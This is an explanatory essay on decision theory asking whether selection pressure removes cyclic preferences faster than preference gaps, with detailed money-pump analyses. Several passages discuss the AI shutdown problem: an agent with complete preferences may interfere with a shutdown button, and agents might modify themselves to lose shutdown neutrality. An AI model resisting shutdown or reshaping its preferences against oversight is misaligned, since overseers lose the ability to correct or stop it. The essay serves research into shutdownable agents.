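# Does Selection Remove Intransitive Preferences Faster Than Preference Gaps?

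## What are intransitive and incomplete preferences, and why might selection treat them differently?

Decision theory is the study of how agents, such as people, firms, animals or computer programs, choose among options, or ought to choose. Most of the theory starts from an agent's ranking of the options, which is usually required to be transitive and complete. A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is ranked at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, X is also ranked at least as high as Z. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Preferences that violate transitivity are called intransitive, and preferences that violate completeness are called incomplete.

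Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about whether a rational person must meet these conditions. Writers on artificial intelligence ask what preferences agents will have if training or market competition keeps weeding out those that waste their resources. An influential answer from 2007 was that the remaining agents will meet both conditions, along with others. A more recent suggestion is that this pressure removes intransitive preferences but largely leaves incomplete ones in place.

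### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists define preference terms using one relation, weak preference, which means "at least as preferred as". For any two options X and Y, it can hold in one direction, in both, or in neither.

| X at least as preferred as Y? | Y at least as preferred as X? | The agent's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y |
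| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Preference gap |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, because in both the agent has no favourite. We can tell them apart by slightly changing one of the options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates this in his essay *The shutdown problem* with a choice between a career as an accountant and a career as a clown. Suppose, using invented salaries, that accountancy pays $60,000, clowning pays $40,000, and a person prefers neither. The accountancy firm then adds $500. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer accountancy, just as she would prefer one of two envelopes holding three dollar bills each if it gained a fourth. More likely, she is still undecided, although she prefers accountancy at $60,500 to accountancy at $60,000. In that case she has a preference gap, meaning that her lack of preference persists after a slight improvement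 (a sweetening) of one option. A slight worsening (a souring) can serve as the same test.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X, and it lacks a preference if it would choose stochastically. Identifying a gap therefore takes three comparisons: the agent chooses stochastically between clowning and the old accountancy offer, still chooses stochastically between clowning and the new offer, and always chooses the new offer over the old one. Other theorists suppose that an agent without a preference keeps what it already has. Thornley objects that some sets of options contain no obvious status quo. The choice of definition also matters for exploitation, because an agent that keeps what it has will refuse swaps that a randomly choosing agent would sometimes accept.

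Gaps also differ in size. A raise of half a million dollars would presumably make the undecided person prefer accounting. Thornley calls preferences like hers locally incomplete. In globally incomplete preferences, no improvement, however large, produces a preference. Ordinary human examples seem to be local, but the gaps in his shutdown proposal are global.

### Three patterns that look intransitive

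The clearest violation of transitivity is a strict cycle. In the 2007 *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. Preferences with no strict cycles of any length are acyclic.

Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but acyclic preferences can be intransitive. For example, an agent might strictly prefer A to B but be indifferent between B and C and between C and A. Because of this indifference, the agent finds B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A. Transitivity would then require it to find B at least as good as A, which contradicts its strict preference for A. These preferences are still acyclic, because the agent has only one strict preference and so cannot have a cycle of them.

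The career example looks similar but doesn't violate transitivity. The person has no preference between clowning and either accountancy offer, yet prefers the new offer to the old. Transitivity is a condition on weak preference, and a gap is the absence of weak preference in either direction. The only weak preference between different options here is for the new offer over the old, so there is no second one to combine it with. When there are gaps, having no preference between clowning and either offer doesn't imply having no preference between the offers.

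This makes the evidence harder to read than one might hope. An agent with the intransitive ties and an agent with a gap behave alike when someone offers them the bare pairs: reliable on one pair, variable on the other two. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to add something small, say a dollar, to C and offer it against A. The extra dollar tips a truly indifferent agent and leaves an agent with a gap as undecided as it was. Without that step, an experimenter could report intransitivity where there is only incompleteness. (Thornley's essay closes the question by definition. He counts anything the agent prefers to B as a sweetening of B, so a lack of preference that persists when A takes the place of B is a gap.)

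### Losses and utility functions

A dominated strategy is a series of choices that gives an agent a worse outcome, by its own preferences, than another series it could have chosen. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent into a dominated strategy even though the agent knows all the offers in advance.

Both ideas usually appear in arguments for expected utility theory, whose modern form goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities. It shows that an agent acts as if it maximised the average value of some numerical utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that a preference for X over Y survive when both are mixed with the same chance of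 a third lottery Z. Continuity requires that if X is preferred to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The theorem gives the conditions for having a utility function, but a separate argument, such as one about money pumps, is needed to show that an agent without one will lose something.

A single utility function can represent an agent's preferences only if they satisfy the first two axioms. If utilities represented the cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, then u(A) would exceed u(B), which would exceed u(C), which would exceed u(A), and no number is greater than itself. A single function can't represent a preference gap either. Let X be clowning, Y the old accountancy offer and Y+ the new one. The agent has no preference between X and Y, so their utilities would have to be equal, and the same goes for X and Y+. But then Y and Y+ would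 have equal utility, even though the agent prefers Y+.

Cycles are a deeper failure than gaps, though. Suppose an agent has one utility function that favours clowning and another that favours accountancy, and it prefers an option only where both functions agree. Both rank accountancy with the raise above accountancy without it, but they disagree about clowning, so clowning stays unranked against either offer. A single function could not capture this pattern. An agent with gaps can therefore look like a committee of consistent agents that acts only when they all agree. No set of functions can represent a strict cycle under this rule, because each function would have to rank every option in the cycle above the next, and so rank the first option above itself.

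### What selection covers

Selection here means any process that makes agents or behaviours with lower payoff rarer. AI systems undergo three main processes of this kind, which differ in what counts as payoff and in which situations count.

In reward-based training, an algorithm adjusts a program's internal parameters so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more frequent. Training selects only for reward, so if an agent cycles through options without losing reward, training does not discourage the cycle, however wasteful it is by the agent's own preferences. Training also shapes behaviour only in the situations that the training environment contains, and in others to which the learned habits happen to generalise.

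Deployed systems that compete for money, customers or computing resources face harsher losses, and they also face adversaries. If a trading program will pay to end up where it began, other traders can profit by finding the sequence of offers that makes it do so. The situations that cause losses can therefore become more common once somebody notices that they are profitable.

When developers replace models, the decision depends on human judgement. A company may retire or retrain a model after a single embarrassing failure, long before the losses are large, or it may tolerate a quirk that causes large losses for years because nobody has measured them. Developers can also decide to keep a trait despite the losses it causes, which matters if the trait is there for safety.

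Omohundro argued that evolution makes animals rational in the circumstances they meet but can leave other irrationalities in place. In the 2007 talk, he described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, he argued, birds that ignored them would have outbred the attackers. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, extended the point to markets, which can put pressure only on behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting. He contrasted both with a self-improving AI, which would examine its own structure and try to remove every vulnerability it could foresee, if that did not take too many resources. Such self-improvement is not selection in the sense used here, because it does not require less successful agents to disappear. It is a second way preferences might change, and an agent could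 use it to close its preference gaps even where selection is too weak to do so.

### Omohundro's argument and the missing axiom

More broadly, Omohundro claimed that all these pressures lead to the same result. Earlier theorists had listed axioms and asked readers to accept that a rational agent obeys them. He thought this was a poor basis for prediction, since nobody can be sure that an AI with a complicated history will obey any particular list. A stronger argument would show that an agent loses something by breaking the axioms. On his account, anything an agent wants to do uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). A vulnerability is anything that uses up these resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view.

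Omohundro's first case is circular preferences, such as those of a traveller who spends time and fuel driving from Palo Alto to San Francisco to Berkeley and back, only to end up where they started. His other cases concern bets, either with known odds, as in roulette, or without them, as in a horse race, where a bookmaker can assemble bets that lose the agent money whatever happens. He concluded that an agent with none of these vulnerabilities must behave as a "rational economic agent", one that maximises expected utility. The abstract of the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), reaches the same conclusion, that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

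Thornley argues that Omohundro's argument leaves out completeness (and continuity, which matters less here). As a result, Omohundro treats preferences without cycles as transitive, and transitive preferences as complete. The undecided job-seeker's preferences are transitive and contain no cycles, but they do not rank clowning against accountancy. The traveller's wasted fuel is no argument against her preferences, because it depends on a cycle. Since an agent needs complete preferences to have a single utility function, Omohundro's conclusion does not follow even if he is right about every vulnerability he describes.

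The objection looks correct. In the talk, circularity is the only fault that Omohundro describes for choices whose outcomes are certain, and ruling out circles guarantees only that an agent's preferences are acyclic. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a later introduction to the same family of arguments, also begins with circular preferences. But the proof's conclusion could still be true, because a separate argument might show that gaps lead to losses. Philosophers have constructed money pumps against agents with gaps, and the dispute is over how much force those pumps have.

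### The asymmetry thesis

The claim under test is that selection should remove cyclic preferences quickly but leave preference gaps in place, or at least erode them far more slowly. An agent with cyclic preferences loses when it meets the right sequence of offers, because it strictly prefers every step towards the loss. An agent with preference gaps loses only if it chooses carelessly in certain sequences, and it can avoid the loss by following a policy for choosing among options it does not rank, without changing its preferences.

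The traveller's circle supports only the prediction that strict cycles will vanish, which is weaker than the prediction of transitive preferences in the last sentence. Predicting full transitivity also requires showing that acyclic violations, such as the intransitive ties above, put an agent at a disadvantage, and the agent's preference gaps may affect whether they do.

The thesis bears on a practical proposal for AI safety. Many researchers fear that a capable AI agent would resist being switched off, since it can achieve more of almost any goal by staying on. Thornley's essay traces part of the difficulty to completeness. A trajectory is a whole possible run of an agent. Suppose an agent makes money for its user. To be useful, it must prefer a long trajectory in which it earns $2 to an equally long one in which it earns $1. Suppose it also lacks a preference between the $1 trajectory and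 a short one that ends early because someone presses the shutdown button. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between those two, and so must prefer the $2 trajectory to the short one. If the long trajectories have many possible earnings, the agent can be indifferent between the short trajectory and at most one of them. In every other case it cares when the button is pressed, and so may have a reason to interfere with it.

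Thornley's remedy is to train agents to have a preference gap between any two trajectories of different length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train both reinforcement-learning agents and language models to try to instil such gaps. The proposal drops completeness but keeps transitivity, which Thornley thinks is simple enough for training to instil. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also lists transitivity among the assumptions of his theorem that agents will reliably prevent shutdown when they prefer the outcome they predict without it.

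So the proposal needs roughly the pattern that the asymmetry thesis predicts. However, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences. If they are right, an agent that starts out neutral about its own shutdown could later have a reason of its own to give up that neutrality. Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems meant to show that agents with incomplete preferences need not play dominated strategies.

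## How does a money pump exploit cyclic preferences, and can the agent escape?

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1. The agent prefers C, so it accepts. The trader then offers B for C and $1, and then A for B and $1. The agent accepts both trades for the same reason and ends up with A and $97. The trader can then start again, and after thirty-three rounds the agent has A and $1.

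At each step the agent weighs one more dollar against an option it prefers, and it never has to choose between $100 and $1, so the pump runs for as long as each preference is worth more than a dollar to it. An agent that would pay nothing to get C instead of A would escape, but that would be an odd sort of strict preference. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y would give up at least some tiny amount to get X. An agent with complete and transitive preferences can't lose in this way even if it considers each offer on its own, because each swap it accepts leaves it with something it ranks at least as high as what it had.

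Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money pump example in 1955, crediting it to Norman Dalkey. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant for the rank, but assistant to full for the salary. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) quotes the passage in which the department head takes $25 to move him from assistant to associate and another $25 to make him a full professor. The head then says that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and that he can arrange that too.

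Cycles like this arise easily when an agent compares options on several criteria. The committee in the previous section has preference gaps because it prefers one option to another only when all its members agree. A committee that decides by majority vote can have cycles instead. If its three members rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), gives a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, where ninety-nine of the criteria favour the move at each step round the cycle.

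### Looking ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the victim could see where the trades were leading and stop. The objection matters because a swindler who knows more than his victims can take money from almost anybody, whatever their preferences. That is why a money pump, as defined earlier, must work on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

Foresight is usually modeled as backward induction. The agent works out what it would do at the last choice, treats that as settled, and then moves back to the choice before it. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) simplifies the basic pump by charging a fee only on the final trade. Let A− be A with $1 less, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B, and C to A−. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B, and any refusal ends the trading.

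At the last offer the agent would take A− over B. Accepting B at the second offer would therefore leave it with A−, and it would rather keep C. Accepting C at the first offer therefore leaves it with C, which it prefers to A. So it accepts the first trade, refuses the second and leaves with C, having paid nothing. Rabinowicz proves that, for cycles of any length, an agent that reasons backwards stops trading before it completes the cycle and never ends up with something it likes less than what it had at the start.

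### A trader who keeps asking

This escape depends on the trader going away after a refusal. In Rabinowicz's own pump, the trader stays and makes exactly three offers, repeating any offer the agent refuses at the next stage. The table lists every situation the agent could face, starting with the last offer, and the outcomes the agent predicts in each.

| Offer | Agent holds | Trader offers | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses | Choice |
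|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A− | A− | B | Accept |
| Third | C | B | B | C | Accept |
| Third | A | C | C | A | Accept |
| Second | C | B | A− | B | Accept |
| Second | A | C | B | C | Accept |
| First | A | C | A− | B | Accept |

The agent accepts every time and ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing three times. Refusing the first offer does not help, because the agent would then make two trades instead of three and end up with B, which it likes less than A−. The same reasoning applies to longer pumps. At every offer, the agent chooses between some total number of trades and one more, and with cyclic preferences it always prefers one more. If the trader charges $1 for each trade and makes 300 offers, the agent goes through the cycle a hundred times and loses $300.

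The backward reasoning has a weakness, though. To decide on the first offer, the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing it. But if accepting is rational, the agent would refuse only by mistake. After one mistake, it might reasonably doubt that it would choose well later, and then it would have no reason to rely on the table's predictions.

### Paying in advance

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with a shorter pump. The agent again holds A and the trader has three offers, but now the trading ends as soon as the agent accepts one.

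| Offer | Trader offers for A | Outcome if it accepts | Outcome if it refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | C | A | Accept |
| Second | B | B | C | Accept |
| First | A− | A− | B | Accept |

The first offer is to pay a dollar and get nothing in return. The agent accepts because it foresees that it would otherwise swap A for B, and it would rather keep A and lose a dollar than end up with B.

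This argument works even if the agent would stop trusting itself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse the first offer. The agent would then reach the second offer still trusting itself. If it were rational to refuse that one too, the agent would reach the third offer and take C, having passed up B, which it prefers. So refusing the second offer can't be rational, and the agent would take B there. But then refusing the first offer means getting B instead of A−, which it prefers to B. So the agent has to accept the first offer and pay.

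In his book, Gustafsson makes this pump the core of his argument that rational preferences are acyclic, and extends it to cycles of any length. The trader first offers the agent its own option minus a fee, and then each of the other options in the cycle in turn. If a one-cent difference never changes the agent's mind, however much it has already lost, the trader can line up about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and the agent pays just over a million dollars at the first offer. Reasoning backward through that many offers would be very demanding for anyone, so we learn more from this result about the preferences than about what a real agent would lose.

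An agent that judges each offer on its own loses in the basic pump but not in the one with the advance payment. There it turns down A− and B because it prefers A to both, and leaves with C. An agent that reasons backwards escapes the basic pump but makes the advance payment in the other. The persistent trader's pump exploits both agents, so he can use it without knowing how an agent reasons.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also discuss an earlier design that needs no predictions. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can swap a unit of A for one of C, swap a unit of C for one of B, and pay a fee to swap a unit of B for one of A. The agent prefers to make each swap whatever it does about the others, but making all three leaves it with the goods it started with, minus the fee. They think this pump is less general because the goods must come in units and the agent's liking for an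 extra unit must not depend on how many it already has.

### Refusing to trade

In both of the pumps that work against agents with foresight, an agent that keeps refusing trades eventually faces a choice between A and C with no further offers to come. To avoid being exploited, it has to keep A, although it prefers C.

An agent with cyclic preferences can also go wrong by refusing to trade. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, describes another problem in which backward induction is self-defeating for such an agent. In a version given by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, a trader offers, free of charge, B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, where A+ is A plus some money. A refusal ends the trading. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A+. It foresees that it would refuse A+ and be left with C, so it would refuse C and keep B, and therefore it refuses B and keeps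 A. It misses a sure gain that an equally far-sighted agent that ranked A+ first, then A, B and C, would have collected by making all three trades.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz do not count this as exploitation, since nobody has taken anything from the agent. The distinction makes little difference to selection, because an agent falls equally far behind its competitors whether it loses a dollar or misses one that they collect.

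### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a better escape in 1990. His resolute agent chooses a plan at the outset and carries it out, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Against the advance-payment pump, it can plan to refuse all three offers and keep A, so the trader gets nothing. But at the last offer it has to turn down C, which it prefers to A.

The other ways of not paying also go against one of the agent's strict preferences at some node. The pump can end only with A, B, C or A−. To end with C, the agent must pass up B at the second offer, and it prefers B to C. To end with B, it must pass up A− at the first offer, and it prefers A− to B. Paying goes against its preference for A over A− only if A is really available, and the agent can get A only by later refusing C.

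This makes the pump forcing, meaning that the agent's strict preferences require every losing step rather than merely permit it. The main dispute in the next section is whether anyone can build such a pump against an agent with preference gaps.

A resolute agent may also have trouble choosing its plan. Each option in a cycle is worse than some other, so ordinary maximising selects none of them. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still find some option worth choosing from the whole set and vicious if it can't, and resolve helps only with benign cycles. He also thinks that people have resolve in varying degrees, and more over short periods than long ones, so he considers it a useful ability but not a requirement of rationality.

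Gustafsson considers six accounts of how a resolute agent might keep to its plan, and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. If the agent acts against its preference at the moment of choice, he thinks it is irrational. If adopting the plan changes its preferences so that they are no longer cyclic, the agent has made the change that the money-pump argument supports. If the plan removes its ability to deviate, the agent has used an option that was not in the original problem, and the trader could charge for it. On two further accounts, the agent cares about keeping to its plan, which redescribes the options. On the last account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, because it does prefer to deviate, but it matters for agents with preference gaps.

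Whether Gustafsson is right about rationality does not affect selection. A resolute agent that reliably keeps its dollar does as well as a transitive one, so selection may not remove the cycle itself and might instead favour the ability to override it. That ability is demanding, since the agent must remember its plan and hold to it against a strict preference in every sequence where it could lose something through the cycle. If we follow Thornley and define preferences by what an agent reliably chooses, an agent that always keeps A at the end of such a sequence no longer prefers C to A in that situation. In either case, selection works against acting on the cycle, which is enough for the first half of the asymmetry thesis.

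### Redescribing the options

Sometimes an apparent cycle disappears when we describe the options more carefully. Levy retells John Broome's story of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but not when he could be in Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options for him, so his preferences contain no cycle.

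An agent in a money pump could try the same defence. It might prefer A− to B in general but rank "A− when I could have kept A" below B, and so refuse to pay in advance. Broome worries that if every difference in circumstances creates a new option, no behaviour could ever count as cyclic. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He argues that the lost chance to keep A is a sunk cost, and that a rational agent gives it no weight. A forum question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, raises the opposite worry, that such arguments leave out the agent's memory of its earlier choices.

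To study selection, we can look at how the agent behaves. If it has transitive preferences over whole sequences of trades and ranks "keep A and pay nothing" above "go round and pay", then no cycle costs it money, however strange its choices between isolated pairs of options look. If it instead enjoys trading and ranks going round the cycle first, it has lost nothing by its own preferences, but it is still $3 poorer after every lap. Redescribing its preferences can change whether it has followed a dominated strategy, but not how much money it has lost.

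### Is the loss only a symptom?

Many philosophers think the lost money isn't what matters. David Lewis argued this about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. In the passage Levy quotes, he observes that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that one can always refuse to do business with them. Lewis thinks the victim's real fault is valuing the same transaction in two contradictory ways.

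Gustafsson made a similar argument about money pumps in 2013. He imagined Mr. S. making a single choice among all three posts. Whichever post Mr. S. takes, he prefers another, so his preferences fail to guide him even if nobody asks for a bribe. Levy replies that someone's preferences between pairs do not determine what they would prefer from a set of three. Maurice, for example, could happily go to Rome.

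Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He imagines a couple who own everything jointly. The wife ranks Y first, X second and Z last, while the husband prefers Z to Y. The couple starts with X. A trader offers the wife Y for X, then the husband Z for Y, then the wife X for Z, and can charge for each swap. The couple ends up paying to get X back, though neither of them has cyclic preferences.

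The couple are poorer whether or not either of them was irrational, so this dispute matters less for selection, which depends on the loss itself. How often the bad situations come up is crucial for selection, because a cycle does the agent no harm if nobody ever exploits it and it never sends the agent round in circles unprompted. The philosophers deliberately set that question aside. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they force a violation of rationality in any possible situation, however unlikely, and says that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. The forcing pump shows that foresight alone won't protect the agent, but not how often the agent will need protection.

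### Intransitive preferences without a cycle

The previous section described an agent that strictly prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. The pumps above do not work on it directly, because it has no strict preference for C over A. Gustafsson turns its preferences into a cycle by adding small losses. Suppose it would pay up to $5 to have A instead of B. Then it prefers A less $2 to B. Since it is indifferent between B and C, it prefers B to C less $1. Since it is indifferent between C and A, it prefers C to A less $2, and we can suppose it also prefers C less $1 to A less $2. Its preferences among A less $2, B, and C less $1 therefore form a cycle, and the trader can proceed as before.

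The trader earns less from this agent than from Mr. S. The trader can charge only for the move from B to A, and has to pay the agent a cent or so on each of the other swaps to be sure it accepts them. A full lap can therefore never bring in more than $5, the value of the agent's one strict preference.

The argument assumes that a small loss tips an indifferent agent towards the other option. That follows from the definition of indifference used here, but it is itself a limited form of transitivity. Gustafsson also offers an argument that avoids this assumption, using three gambles on a three-sided die. On the die's three sides, the first gamble pays A, B and C respectively, the second pays B, C and A, and the third pays C, A and B. However the die lands, the agent likes the first gamble's payoff at least as much as the second's, and on one side it strictly prefers the first's. The same holds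 for the second gamble against the third, and the third against the first. An agent that prefers gambles with this advantage therefore has a strict cycle among the three.

Neither method works if the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. That pattern is also intransitive, and Gustafsson rules it out only by first arguing that rational preferences must be complete.

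## When do preference gaps lead an agent into a loss?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats completeness as already established when he argues for transitivity, for continuity and for the form of independence that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. If agents can keep preference gaps without being led into losses, all of these arguments lose a premise, and an agent can avoid losses without maximising expected utility.

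Many writers on AI safety believed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent either acts as if it maximises expected utility or is liable to follow a dominated strategy. In 2023 Thornley went through these theorems and argued that none of them shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey give only the conditions for having a utility function. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some suitable assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

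Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, since anyone can check their premises. That leaves money pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

### Two trees

The job-seeker described earlier has no preference between clowning (B) and accountancy at $60,000 (A). She also has no preference between clowning and accountancy at $60,500 (A+) or $59,500 (A−), although she prefers more pay to less within accountancy.

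In the souring tree, the accountancy offer lapses tonight. She can sign, or she can wait until tomorrow and choose between clowning and accountancy at $59,500. In the sweetening tree, she can sign with the accountants for good, or she can start work as a clown, in which case the firm will offer her $60,500 to switch. She knows all this in advance.

```
SOURING TREE                     SWETENING TREE

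First choice                     First choice
 |-- keep A                       |-- keep A
 |-- go on to second choice       |-- take B, go on to second choice
      |-- B                            |-- keep B
      |-- A-                           |-- swap B for A+
```

Ending up with A− in the souring tree is a loss by the agent's own preferences, because she could have had A. Ending up with A in the sweetening tree is also a loss, because she could have had A+. Clowning is never a loss, because she prefers none of the other options to it.

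The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the souring tree in 1997, and Gustafsson analyses it in his book. He would not count the missed raise in the sweetening tree as exploitation, because passing up a sure gain is not by itself a sign of irrationality. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of ever better offers, with a penalty for accepting them all. Even an agent that simply prefers more money to less has to pass up a sure gain somewhere in that series.

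Both losses depend on the gap being wider than the change in salary. Gustafsson points out that if an agent had complete preferences and we merely relabelled each case of indifference as a gap, the agent would be no easier to exploit.

### Careless choice

The job-seeker's outcome depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. Suppose she takes each decision on its own and picks arbitrarily among the available jobs, excluding any that she likes less than another available job. If she flips a fair coin each time, she ends up with A− in the souring tree one time in four and misses the raise in the sweetening tree half the time. The table compares this rule with four more careful ones.

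| Rule | Possible results in the souring tree | Possible results in the sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pick arbitrarily among undominated options, one choice at a time | A, B or A− (loss) | A (missed gain), B or A+ |
| Keep what you have unless offered something you prefer | A | A (missed gain) |
| Caprice rule: never choose anything worse than an option you turned down | A or B | A (missed gain), B or A+ |
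| Caprice rule extended to whole plans | A or B | B or A+ |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) | A or B | B or A+ |

Even the careless agent never has to lose, because at each step towards A− it could have done something else without going against any preference. This makes the souring tree a non-forcing money pump. Gustafsson thinks such pumps are implausible ways to make money, because the victim may take B and give the trader A in exchange, which leaves the trader with no profit.

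That is less reassuring if the trader can repeat his offers. Suppose he offers the agent whichever of A and B it doesn't hold 300 times, for $1 a swap, and the $1 charge never gives the agent a preference between swapping and refusing. An agent that decides by flipping a coin accepts about 150 offers and loses about $150, half of what the agent with cyclic preferences lost to the persistent trader over the same number of offers. An agent with gaps therefore keeps its losses small only if it chooses with some care. Unlike an agent with a cycle, it can do that without overriding any strict preference.

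### Keeping what one has

The simplest way for an agent with preference gaps to guard against a loss is to accept a swap only for something it strictly prefers. Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. No utility function over toppings represents its preferences, but Wentworth saw nothing wrong with it, since it need not follow a dominated strategy. Such an agent keeps A in the souring tree, and the trader with 300 offers earns nothing from it.

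It also keeps A in the sweetening tree, where it misses the raise. Wentworth later retracted his claim for this reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* he and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together, with either of them able to veto a change. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can't swap mushroom directly for pepperoni, they can stay stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell infer that the pair should sign a contract that in effect completes their joint preferences, but a better rule for choosing would also solve the problem.

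Foresight alone would not give the agent a reason to accept the first swap. An agent that knows A+ is coming also knows that, once it holds B, it will refuse to swap B for A+, because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. So it expects to be left with B if it accepts.

### The Caprice rule

Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. In the souring tree, a job-seeker who has turned down accountancy at $60,000 will not accept it at $59,500 (A−), so she becomes a clown (B). This goes against none of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A− to B. To follow the rule, she only has to remember what she turned down.

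Thornley argues that the rule never makes an agent go against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will get, and can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

1. The agent goes on only if it strictly prefers A to at most one of B and C. If it preferred A to both, it would foresee this and keep A.
2. Suppose the rule then forced it to go against a strict preference. The rule would have to forbid the option it likes better at the second choice. Say that option is B. Then the agent prefers A to B, which is why the rule forbids B, and it prefers B to C.
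3. By transitivity, it prefers A to C. So it prefers A to both B and C, which contradicts the first step.

The proof extends to trees with more outcomes.

The argument requires transitivity. In the pattern that ended the previous section, an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. It may pass up A, since it doesn't prefer A to C. But the rule then forbids B and leaves it with C, although it prefers B. Following this rule therefore lets an agent keep its gaps without loss only if its strict preferences are already transitive, so one half of the asymmetry thesis depends on the other.

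The assumptions about foresight matter less, at least for an agent that can always refuse a swap and keep what it has. Suppose its current holding isn't worse than anything it has turned down. When it gets a new offer, it can accept if it prefers the new option and otherwise keep what it has. If it keeps its holding, that holding still isn't worse than anything it has turned down. If it accepts, the new option can't be worse than anything it turned down earlier, because by transitivity its old holding would have been worse too. An agent that trades this way never ends up with something worse than an option it gave up, however long the trading lasts and however little it knows about future offers. The trader who charged $1 a swap can sell the agent B once, but the agent then refuses to pay for A again.

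### Why the rule must cover whole plans

As worded, the Caprice rule does not guarantee that the job-seeker gets the raise in the sweetening tree. If she signs with the accountants at the start, she has turned down only clowning, which she doesn't prefer to accountancy. So the rule allows her to keep A, although she could have reached A+ in two steps.

To rule this out, the agent must also look forward and never settle for an option if it could later get something it prefers. Thornley added this requirement in his reply to Wentworth and Lorell. His broader version, which he named the Caprice Rule, applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent discards any sequence if another available sequence would leave it with something it prefers, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening tree, this leaves the sequences ending in B and A+.

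Petersen reached a similar rule more formally, starting from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices that the philosopher Bradley proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first strikes out every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then strikes out any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one already struck out, and repeats this step until it can strike out no more. Suppose it prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a preference gap between X and Z. If it struck out only Y, it could still choose Z, which it considers exactly as good as Y. Strong Maximality strikes out Z as well, leaving only X.

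The extra step matters only for intransitive preferences like these. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it also prefers X to Z, and the rule eliminates Z in the first round. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. This condition, Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity.

Dynamic Strong Maximality applies the idea to plans. At each point the agent may follow a plan if it passes the Strong Maximality test among the plans still open and no plan that was open earlier was better. In the souring tree, the second condition rules out A− because the plan of keeping A, which was open at the start, was better, even though nothing open at the second choice beats A−.

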